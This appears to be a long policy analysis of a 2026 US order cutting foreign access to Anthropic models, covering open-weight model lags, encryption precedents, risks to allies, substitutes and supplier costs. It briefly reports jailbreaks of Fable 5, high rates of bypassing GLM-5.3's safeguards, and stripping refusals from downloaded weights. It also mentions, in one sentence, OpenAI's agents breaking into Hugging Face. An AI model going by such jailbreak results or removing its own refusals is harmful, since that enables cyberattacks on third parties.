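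Meanwhile, closed models have kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected simulated network in which the institute had planted no route of attack. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

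Those results should be discounted somewhat, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, the network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Even so, the best closed models gained a new ability between July and December.

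### How long a restriction could last

If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, restricting access to Fable 5 would not have delayed anyone seeking what Amazon's researchers got from it, because models outside the US government's control could already produce the same results.

Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits remained out of general reach for longer. Anthropic announced the model in April, and GLM-5.3 came close to it on ExploitBench about four months later, in August. Roughly half of that lead had gone by the time Lutnick sent his letter on 12 June. Mythos 5's lead was probably longer, since GLM-5.3 did not match it. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one would match Mythos 5, released on 9 June, between early October 2026 and early January 2027. On the same assumption, someone would publish an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy by about July 2027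 at the latest.

These dates are rough, and recent forecasts have tended to underestimate the speed of progress. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's large jump. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 came close. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

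A lead could also last longer if China starts keeping its most capable models closed, because the best freely available model could then fall further behind.

The lag is how long attackers who need a free model have to wait, but a well-funded intelligence service may not have to wait that long. It can use American models under false pretences, as the group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 did, or develop its own without publishing them. A restriction on foreign users therefore delays criminals more reliably than it delays the military intelligence agencies that Lutnick named in his letter.

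### The encryption precedent

Cody compares the June order with American controls on encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. According to The Economist's editorial in The Straits Times, the government began blocking exports when modern cryptography emerged in the 1970s. Officials classed strong encryption as a munition, and software companies generally had to sell weaker versions abroad.

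The controls stopped working once people could get strong encryption without buying it from a company. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated for years whether he had illegally exported a munition, but never charged him. His supporters also published the program's source code as a printed book, which anyone abroad could scan and turn back into software.

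The government tried a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted communications while leaving officials a way to read them, but it failed. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's milder controls, and in 2000 it removed most of the remaining limits on ordinary products. Cody attributes the change to officials realising that they could not contain published mathematics. The Economist adds that Washington accepted a trade-off between having secure allies and being able to read other countries' secrets. American software companies, which were losing foreign sales, had also lobbied hard for the change.

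Open-weight models closely resemble PGP, although the largest ones need expensive servers and PGP ran on a home computer. Hosted models differ more, because selling access doesn't give foreign users a copy, so Washington can enforce a restriction on Fable 5 much better than it could have enforced one on PGP. It still can't stop a foreign laboratory from building an equivalent, which on current evidence takes months, while the encryption controls lasted about two decades.

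The encryption precedent is also weaker because encryption and AI models differ in the harm they can do. Encryption mainly protects its user, so relaxing the controls made ordinary people abroad safer. A model that builds exploits can be used to protect the user's own systems or to attack someone else's, which makes a temporary restriction easier to justify.

### Which models a restriction can hold back

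Restricting access protects most when a hosted model is clearly ahead of all others and the developer has not yet released it widely. Mythos Preview met those conditions in April, and GPT-6.2 Astra without its hacking safeguards may meet them now. Even then, the protection lasts a few months, and defenders need to have the model during that time. Controls on the weights could protect for longer, because a rival who obtained the weights would not need to develop an equivalent model.

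A public hosted model with strong safeguards is a poor target for access restrictions if other models already have the ability that worries officials. Users move to those models, and some will choose Chinese ones. Z.ai's share price rose by 30% after it released GLM-5.2 during the shutdown, according to Immersive Labs. It then makes more sense to fix the safeguard and close the accounts of people who misuse the model.

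An American order on access does almost nothing to restrict open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks, and users who download the weights can alter the model to remove its refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly does not cover open models either.

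Organisations whose attackers have these models have to rely on better defences, which can include open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in this July. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any assessment of hacking risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

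## Whether Washington would withhold models from allies

The State Department and its critics disagree most about whether Washington would use its power over American models against its allies. The June order gives mixed evidence, because it covered two models and officials seem to have had a different worry about each.

### What officials wanted in June

Some people think officials issued the order to get a faulty model off the market, and that foreigners lost access because export law was the quickest way to compel an unwilling company. Others think officials wanted to keep Mythos-level hacking ability out of foreign hands, and that the jailbreak sped up a decision they were already considering.

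For Fable 5, the first reading fits better. Before sending the letter, officials had asked Anthropic to pause the new models altogether, as Axios reported that night, so they were willing for Americans to lose access too. Besides Amazon's jailbreak, The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* describes one that a well-known figure in the model-breaking community shared on 10 June in an X post that Americans could read as easily as anyone. Foreigners and Americans both regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

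Officials had worried since April about who was using Mythos. That month, The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the administration objected to a wider rollout because of security and computing capacity. Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, summarises The Washington Post's account of a later dispute over the partner list, in which Anthropic went several days without naming the 50 or so organisations it had added, and officials began to consider export controls.

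One of the additions was SK Telecom. The White House had the company's access revoked days before the June order, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom denies ties to China, though The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* notes that its parent group has large business interests there and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. Nobody has published evidence that SK Telecom misused Mythos or passed it on. Tom's Hardware dates its admission to early June, so officials can't have worried about SK Telecom itself for weeks, although they may well have worried about companies whose names they hadn't seen.

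Lutnick's stated reason, the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would get the models, fits this history better than it fits a jailbreak. So does the order in which he let users back. Semafor reported that on 26 June he readmitted more than 100 American institutions to Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. A French engineer at one of those institutions could then use the model, but one at France's cybersecurity agency could not. Access no longer depended on nationality, and Commerce seems to have trusted American employers to supervise foreigners more than it trusted foreign employers, including those in allied countries.

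There is a fairly innocent explanation. Officials had said they needed time to harden American national security systems, and most governments would protect their own networks first. But that doesn't reassure an ally much, because its networks were exposed to the same attackers in the meantime.

The treatment of rival companies is harder to interpret. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what the Amazon report described, yet no comparable letter to OpenAI has become public. House members asked the department, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, whether it had evaluated every model against the same standard and whether it had sent or planned similar notices to other developers. If officials had wanted to keep that level of ability from all foreigners, they would have had little reason to leave GPT-5.5 on sale in Berlin. This suggests that something about Anthropic mattered,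 perhaps its refusal to pause, its handling of the partner list or its older quarrel with the Pentagon. But when OpenAI had its own "Mythos-like" model two weeks later, officials also asked for a restricted launch, and they had no need to compel OpenAI because it agreed.

The order does not look like an attempt to hurt allies. Bertuzzi (2026) notes in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that it came just as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership. A government trying to put pressure on the EU would be unlikely to do so while seeking its signature. There is also no sign that anyone in Washington considered the harm to allies before acting. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier complained that safety measures should not discriminate against trusted partners, but the order's fault was almost the opposite, because it made no distinction between France and Russia.

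### Earlier cut-offs

One episode can't settle the question, so critics point to older cases. They most often cite Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, who lost his Microsoft email. Trump sanctioned him in February 2025 over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May, AP's *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (2025) reported that his bank accounts had also been frozen and that American staff at the court risked arrest if they travelled home.

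Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to journalists, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The denial doesn't contradict AP's report, because Microsoft was talking about the court as a customer and AP had reported that one man lost his account.

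Allied governments had trouble finding out more about the case. In 2025 the British government was asked what it meant for its own use of Microsoft products. It answered that the company had strongly denied blocking Khan and that further comment would be inappropriate (Parallel Parliament, *Microsoft*, 2025). In February 2026 a Microsoft vice-president, Hugh Milward, gave evidence to the British Parliament in which he compared the court's role to that of Parliament's own digital service, which can switch an MP's email on or off. Microsoft later corrected his evidence and apologised to the committee for the inaccuracy, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

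An American sanction on one person was enough to cut him off from a hosted service in an allied country, and no order naming Microsoft has come to light. The case does not show that Washington tried to shut down the court's systems. But the same sanctions would require an American AI developer to close a listed person's account, even if that person's government was friendly to the United States.

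Ukraine's experience in March 2025 is closer to what critics fear. Days after Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued in front of cameras at the White House, the United States paused arms deliveries and intelligence sharing. The American satellite company Maxar said Washington had also suspended Ukrainian accounts on the government's service for sharing commercial satellite images. The pause ended about a week later, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* reports that the episode made Europeans fear similar treatment.

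In this case Washington made a political demand of a partner, cut off a hosted service by closing accounts, and restored it when the partner gave way. But the United States was supplying most of this help as aid, while withdrawing a commercial model would mean lost sales. Ukraine is also not a treaty ally, although that will not reassure a country like Denmark, a treaty ally that has faced threats over Greenland.

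The F-35 claims are much weaker. CSIS describes a sudden spread of rumours in Europe that Washington could remotely disable the American fighter jet. Nobody has produced evidence of such a device, and the American office that runs the F-35 programme has denied that one exists. The better-founded worry is that the aircraft depend on American software updates, mission data and spare parts. An air force denied these would keep flying for a time, but its fleet would slowly become less useful. A customer would be in a similar position if Washington blocked only the next version of a model.

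After the Second World War, the United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear weapons programme, and it resumed cooperation in the 1950s, after Britain had developed its own weapons. The Economist's editorial in The Straits Times uses the case to argue that control over a technology depends partly on whether others can develop it independently. Washington also withheld its most important technology from a close wartime ally for years, even though the two countries had no quarrel comparable to the present ones.

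The most direct precedent is the case of SK Telecom, a company in an allied country. US officials quietly had the developer cut off its access to a frontier model, and the reason they gave concerned China, not Korea. Many large companies in Europe and Asia have Chinese subsidiaries, partners or investors, and for them this is probably a more realistic risk than a cutoff of their whole country.

### What a cut-off would cost the United States

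Four months before the June order, Milward gave the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee the standard argument against alarm. He said that technology is one of America's greatest exports, so there is little sense in cutting off an ally that pays for it (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered, "They were threatening to invade Greenland."

Foreign customers matter a great deal to the developers. Anthropic says that 80 per cent of its consumer use is overseas, according to the Economist editorial. The overseas share of revenue could be quite different, because many consumers pay nothing and large businesses pay the most. Even so, a developer that lost its foreign users would have to spread the cost of training its models over far fewer customers.

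Investors noticed the danger within days. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reports that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI in the hope of profiting from the best models, which they can't do if the government cuts off access whenever they succeed. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote in a research note that a lasting restriction would be bad news for American technology firms. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," he said. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public and needed to show revenue growth, which would have been limited if customers hesitated to sign contracts.

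The June shutdown probably cost Anthropic less than it seemed to. Fable 5 was expensive to run, and the company had planned to include it in paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra for it, so the order in effect cut short a period when Anthropic was subsidising its users.

The greater harm comes later, as buyers change their plans. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute, told Axios that customers would now expect the same risk with future models from OpenAI and Google, which gives open models "a big advantage". He said every export control encourages alternative suppliers, and gave the example of Chinese restrictions on rare earths, which led other countries to look at mining their own. Tech Policy Press' *Washington Could Activate a Kill Switch to Terminate European Access* had similarly predicted that threats alone might speed up the growth of rival cloud services.

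Such losses would also work against the administration's own policy. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to ensure that allies build on American technology. In June, foreign buyers risked hearing the message "Don't build your future on U.S. AI," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

The order also did harm at home, because many of Anthropic's employees are foreign. The Economist called it self-defeating to freeze research at America's best laboratory, and the Commerce Department evidently came to see the problem, since Lutnick exempted those employees on 26 June. But the exemption also makes another order less damaging at home. Officials can now reuse a letter that lists approved organisations and exempts the developer's staff, and a second order could spare most Americans from the start.

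### Why a smaller threat is easier to believe

A threat is credible if the target believes that carrying it out would hurt the other side less than backing down. By that standard, a threat to cut all of Europe off from all American models is hard to believe. A cutoff would immediately wipe out much of the American AI industry's foreign business, and customers who had switched entirely to other suppliers would have little reason to return.

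A partial cut-off would cost far less than a full one. Mythos 5 goes to a couple of hundred organisations at most, so removing the few in one country would barely affect Anthropic's income. But those few might protect the country's banks or power grid, and they would lose their best tool for finding flaws. Axios reported that the June shutdown hurt allies' cyber capabilities. Washington could also withhold only the next version. Customers would hardly notice at first, and officials could describe the delay as a longer test.

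Short cut-offs also carry little risk of losing customers, because few can replace a supplier within a week or two. But they hurt the target less than long ones, so they extract fewer concessions. A week without satellite images was serious for an army under attack, though a ministry in peacetime could go without its best model for a week and refuse the demand, particularly if it kept a substitute ready.

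Sometimes a proposed restriction does damage without ever taking effect. Chavez recounts that in February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a small Swiss bank. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, and the Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in serious trouble with its own regulator, so the American proposal wasn't the only cause. A healthy company would have had more reason to hold out, though few could survive long without access to dollars. Hardly any company today depends that heavily on one AI model.

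The officials who decide on a threat also don't pay most of its cost. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk, bore the loss of its own sales, and some of its customers could move to OpenAI. Industry lobbying is therefore likely to restrain officials more when an order covers every American developer than when it covers one.

On the other hand, the administration does back away from threats against allies. Charlie Maynard, a British MP, reminded Milward that in January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight NATO members over Greenland and then dropped the idea. An ally that expects Washington to retreat may decide to wait out a threat to withhold models. If officials then wanted their next threat taken seriously, they would have a reason to carry this one out, at least briefly.

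On present evidence, Washington seems unlikely to punish an ally by cutting off all its access to American models. It is more likely that allies would again lose access in an emergency that has little to do with them, or that individual companies would lose it over their links with China. Deliberate pressure on an ally through a narrow restriction falls somewhere between these in likelihood. Washington has restricted intelligence to put pressure on Ukraine, but no public evidence shows that it has done the same to anyone with an AI model.

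### What would change the assessment

The clearest evidence for the critics would be an American official tying model access to an unrelated demand, such as one about tariffs or the regulation of American platforms, even if only in a leaked negotiating note. A second order that cut off allied governments but kept a model running for Americans would also be strong evidence, because officials could no longer explain the loss of foreign access as a side effect of Anthropic's inability to separate foreign users from American ones.

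Delays need more careful interpretation. An allied agency may wait a month longer than its American counterpart simply because it is harder to vet. But the security explanation would become hard to believe if well-vetted agencies in Britain, Japan and France kept waiting several months for each new model, and the wait shortened whenever their governments made a concession on another issue.

Washington could make its case much stronger by giving up some of its freedom to cut off allies. Chavez proposes that officials cut off an ally only for listed reasons, such as diversion to banned users or theft of model weights, and normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem first. G7 leaders reportedly discussed a trusted-partner channel in June, but Reiners wrote in October that American controls on frontier models had only tightened since. An emergency order that exempted vetted allied institutions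 from its first day would probably persuade more people than another diplomatic cable. A bitter trade dispute in which access never came up would probably do the same, although outsiders might not learn of a threat if the ally quietly gave in.

The government already has some of the missing evidence. Commerce could publish its June evaluation of the two models and the results of any tests it ran on their rivals, which would show whether it applied one standard to all developers. It could also outline its concern about SK Telecom. If that concern rested on specific conduct, other companies with business in China could judge their own risk. If it rested only on the parent group's commercial ties, many firms in allied countries would have reason to expect the same treatment.

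## How far other countries could replace American models

The harm from another order would depend on what customers could use instead. The easiest substitute is an older American model. In June, Anthropic's customers could go back to Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

This fallback works only if an order names particular models. If Washington restricted one developer entirely, its customers could still move to another American company. If it restricted every American developer, foreigners would keep only the open-weight models that American firms had already published, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which are weaker than the companies' best models. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, gpt-oss-120b scores 141, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, scores 150. For anything better than the open-weight models, a country cut off from American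 models would have to use Chinese or European ones.

### The lag in months

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. For example, Epoch gave Kimi K2.6, which came out in China on 20 April, a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten five months earlier. These estimates are rough, and Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159.

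Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a similar gap in September using data on how long a task each model can finish. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of the gap as 4.4 months and notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models.

The newest figures come from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open-weight releases, in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) ("How do open-source AI models led by Chinese companies compare with proprietary ones?"). For each open-weight model, he finds the earliest closed model on general sale that had scored at least as well by the day the weights came out. On 3 December, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open-weight one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days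 before that. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in early November, but it grows by a day for every day without a better open release. Most of the models he tracks trailed by two to six months when they came out.

Raschka scores every model on one fixed version of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, because the company often changes the tests behind its main index. After a change in September, Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models in the world, scored 53. An open-weight model small enough for a single server had scored 52.6 under the previous version. Comparing those two scores would wrongly suggest that the server model is almost as good as Fable 5.1.

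There are two reasons to think the real gap is wider than Raschka's figures suggest. He counts only models on general sale, so an agency that lost access to a restricted model such as Mythos 5 would fall further back. Developers' models may also do better on public tests than on unfamiliar work. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that still holds, a four-month lag could really be nearly eight months. But the post also notes that tests may underrate open models, because people often run them through outside hosts whose setups may make them perform worse.

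By Mozilla's count, the gap between open and closed models fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing by February 2025, after the release of DeepSeek-R1. It then widened to 3.3 points as American companies released models that reason at length before answering, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

### European models and the machines to run them

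Europe's own models are further behind than China's. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Mozilla's September ranking of open models put three Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8, among the leaders and Medium 3.5, from the French company Mistral, well below them. Mistral has since published the weights of a newer model, Large 4. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* puts Large 4 alongside Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the test results the article highlights belong to Chinese models. A European government that had to replace American models this winter would therefore probably choose a Chinese one, unless it accepted a larger drop in quality.

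It would also need somewhere to run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* ("Moonshot opens the weights of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro") that the files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. For the slightly older Kimi K3, Mozilla listed a setup with at least 64 AI chips, which is a large purchase for a hospital, though an ordinary one for a cloud company.

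Smaller models need much less hardware but perform worse. In early September, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points below. The four-month estimate compares models running on large professional servers, so a ministry that wants to run a substitute on smaller hardware in its own building should expect a longer lag.

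### Office work and computer security

For much office work, such as summarising contracts or drafting letters, a model only has to be good enough, and one that is four months newer adds little. RedMonk, an American research firm, thinks closed models became far more useful in November 2025 and treats the level they reached then as good enough. It judges that open-weight models reached the same level by April 2026, or July at the latest, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026) ("Over 60% of the AI models companies use are now Chinese").

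The results Moonshot published with Kimi K3.1 Pro show how much the gap depends on the task. Moonshot chose the tests and ran at least some of them itself, so the results probably overstate its model's abilities. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open, Chinese) | GLM-5.3 (open, Chinese) | Claude Opus 5.5 (US) | GPT-6 Astra (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA: routine business tasks across several apps | 73.3 | 62.2 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
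| AA-Briefcase: long office projects, rated partly head to head | 1678 | 1507 | 1803 | 1569 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: work at a computer's command line | 65.7 | 41.8 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science: scientific computing | 38.1 | 8.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a web browser | 74.7 | 54.4 | 91.0 | 100 |

A company that wanted to automate invoices could switch to K3.1 Pro and might notice no difference except the lower price, but a laboratory doing scientific computing would notice much weaker performance. GLM-5.3 is well behind on nearly every measure, so a country that relied on open models would depend on one or two developers to keep up.

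In computer security, by contrast, a defender has to keep up with the attacker. K3.1 Pro is enough against criminals who use the same free models, but perhaps not against a foreign intelligence service with a model four months newer. The lag in this field is also longer than average, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's October estimate.

Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit misuse. The published model solves 81% of the problems on Moonshot's internal security test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. Still, a substitute can sometimes serve a defender better than the original. RedMonk reports that Hugging Face used GLM against the July break-in only after safeguards had stopped leading closed models from helping.

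### What a test score leaves out

Businesses still prefer closed models. Mozilla found that 73% of large companies had adopted closed AI and 57% had adopted open models. Among developers who use open models, 51% get them into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla attributes this more to a lack of tools for running open models and doubts about trusting them than to the models' ability.

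A French insurer might have built its claims software on an American model. Its engineers would have written and tested instructions for that model, connected it to the company's databases and trained the staff. A substitute with the same test score may follow the instructions differently, so they would have to check everything again. If the insurer switched to an open-weight model, it would also have to take over updates, security and faults from the American provider, or pay a host to handle them. Artificial Analysis warns that its index may not fit every use and that its tests are mainly in English, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a model works well in French.

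Data rules can favour or discourage replacing an American model with a Chinese one, depending on how the Chinese model is run. A European insurer that runs the model on its own machines sends no customer records to anyone, which is an advantage over the American service it lost. If it rents access from the Chinese developer instead, the records go to a company under Chinese law, which European privacy rules would make difficult.

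Moonshot's licence lets anyone use and modify K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The insurer would be well below that limit, but a European host that gained many former customers of American companies might pass it quickly and would then need Moonshot's consent to continue.

### Chips, hosts and download sites

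Replacing the model does not by itself end dependence on the United States. Z.ai sells its models through American cloud companies such as AWS, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A customer in Berlin who switches to Z.ai's GLM on AWS still depends on servers that an American company controls. Moonshot published its model weights on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and Washington could order that American site to remove them. Anyone who wants an open-weight model for emergencies should therefore download and test it beforehand.

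Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported in July that some US officials wanted to put the makers of Chinese models on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using the models. RedMonk describes White House hints at a ban and sanctions, followed by an open letter against restrictions. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed the letter, including Microsoft and, a day late, Google and OpenAI. A ban aimed at American companies would not affect copies on European machines, but American cloud providers, which many foreign customers use, would have to drop the models.

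Chips are the hardest part to replace because American companies design most of the AI chips used in data centres. After a cut-off, expanding a data centre would be much harder than keeping an existing one running, especially in the five countries that now need licences under the November rule. Huawei's Ascend chips are one alternative. In IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026) ("Huawei announces same-day support for running Kimi K3.1 Pro"), the company says these chips could run the model from the day its weights were released. That makes a system with no American parts possible, but the buyer would depend on China for both the chips and the model.

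A country could also fall behind even if it kept its chips and its copy of the model, because it has no say over the next version. Meta used to publish the weights of its Llama models but has since moved to a closed model, Muse Spark. Moonshot tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and K3, and Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest Qwen model. These were business decisions and did not require a government order.

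### Chinese limits on Chinese models

China is preparing its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would require a developer to get a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

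No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), but four had passed the second, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The third is vague because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and a high place on a single measure, such as usage, might be enough.

The draft does not restrict foreigners from using a Chinese model over the internet, but it treats putting a restricted model on servers abroad as an export. Lutnick's letter did nearly the opposite, since it mainly stopped people from using a hosted model. A government that wants independence would find the Chinese approach less convenient, because it needs the weights.

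The exemption for published technology makes the controls considerably less restrictive. Weights that are already public are exempt, and the ministry has offered automatic licences for some open-source work. It is unclear whether a developer would need permission to publish a large new model. ChinaTalk notes that the export registration form, compulsory since 16 October, includes exports made without a contract, and suggests that these could include open releases.

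Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 4 November, while that registration rule was in force. So Beijing has not stopped open releases, but this one is weak evidence of what will happen under the final rules, because developers have a reason to publish before those rules arrive. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still called the measures a proposal on 3 December, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models now but is showing that it could.

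The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and to keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk points out that China has lately used the same list to protect technologies that give it leverage over other countries, such as rare earth processing. Either motive could lead to the same rule. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes that Indian companies using DeepSeek and Qwen now face uncertainty about future releases, a worry much like the one the June order created about American models.

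Security officials have published more about open-weight models in general than about relying on Chinese ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute considers it a benefit that no provider can change or shut down open-weight models, but sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" because users can remove the safeguards. Chinese models also carry risks from their origin, since running one domestically stops data from leaving the country but doesn't undo anything the developer trained into the weights. Buyers can test for slanted answers or insecure code, but no test can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. Reiners points out that the EU has only recently come to share American concerns about Chinese technology, just as its best fallback for American AI has turned out to be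 Chinese.

Some customers are already moving toward Chinese models. Mint reports that use of the leading Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, tripled in June, while use of American ones rose by two-thirds. It attributes this partly to Washington's unpredictability, though price and the release of GLM-5.2 that month surely explain some of the increase. OpenRouter also attracts developers who shop around, so its users may switch more readily than other customers. Between May and September 2025, closed models accounted for 96% of spending on models there.

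### What a second supplier is worth

After the June order, the law firm Steptoe advised businesses not to let anything critical depend on a single model. For illustration, suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of losing its main model for 18 days, and each lost day costs it €200,000. The outage would cost €3.6 million, so the expected loss is €360,000 a year. That is the most the company should pay per year for a second supplier that could take over at once and do the work equally well.

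The answer changes a great deal with the odds and the length of the loss:

| Yearly chance | 3-day loss | 18-day loss | 90-day loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | €12,000 | €72,000 | €360,000 |
| 10% | €60,000 | €360,000 | €1.8 million |
| 25% | €150,000 | €900,000 | €4.5 million |

A 2% chance of losing the model for three months justifies as much spending as a 10% chance of losing it for 18 days. Nobody can estimate these odds well from a single order, so a company would do better to check whether its decision holds across several rows than to argue over one figure.

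Real substitutes take longer to start and prevent less of the loss than the calculation assumes. If switching takes two days and the substitute prevents only 70% of the daily loss, the value of preparing falls from €360,000 to €224,000 in the 18-day case. In the three-day case it falls from €60,000 to €14,000, because the substitute runs for only the last day of the outage. The figures for long outages are also too high for many companies. A company that could find and install a replacement within 30 days without preparing saves at most 30 days of losses by preparing, so at 10% odds the 90-day case is worth €600,000, not €1.8 million.

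The choice of supplier depends on which developers an order might cover. Suppose the 10% risk is made up of an 8% risk of an order against one developer and a 2% risk of an order against every American developer. A second American supplier that matched the first would be worth €288,000 a year, since it would help only in the first case. An open-weight model on European servers would help in both cases, but if it prevented only 70% of the loss, it would be worth €252,000. The American supplier is then the better choice, unless the risk of the wider order rises above 3% while the total stays at 10%.

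A company could justify paying more than these sums, as people do when they insure a house, if losing access for 90 days would bankrupt it. Open-weight models are often cheaper to use, so using one for routine work all year may recover part of the cost and keep the substitute tested. For a hospital or a power grid, some of the harm can't be measured in euros. A government also has to plan for thousands of organisations switching suppliers on the same day, when the second suppliers may not have enough chips for everyone.

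## What other governments have done since June 2026

After the June order, governments asked Washington for assured access to American models and funded alternatives or drafted laws to support them. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects countries to combine the two approaches, since hardly anyone thinks full independence is feasible. By early December 2026, no American commitment to keep models available to a particular ally had become public. Work on alternatives had gone further, though much of it had begun before the order.

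### The European Union joins Pax Silica

The EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, while both Anthropic models were still off. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's top digital policy official, signed the declaration at the State Department on 23 June, according to XYZ's Polish-language report *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece signed the same day. Member states had given preliminary consent at the start of the month and did not withdraw it after the order. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the EU's accession on 25 June, according to CNA's *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing AI, chip supply chains*.

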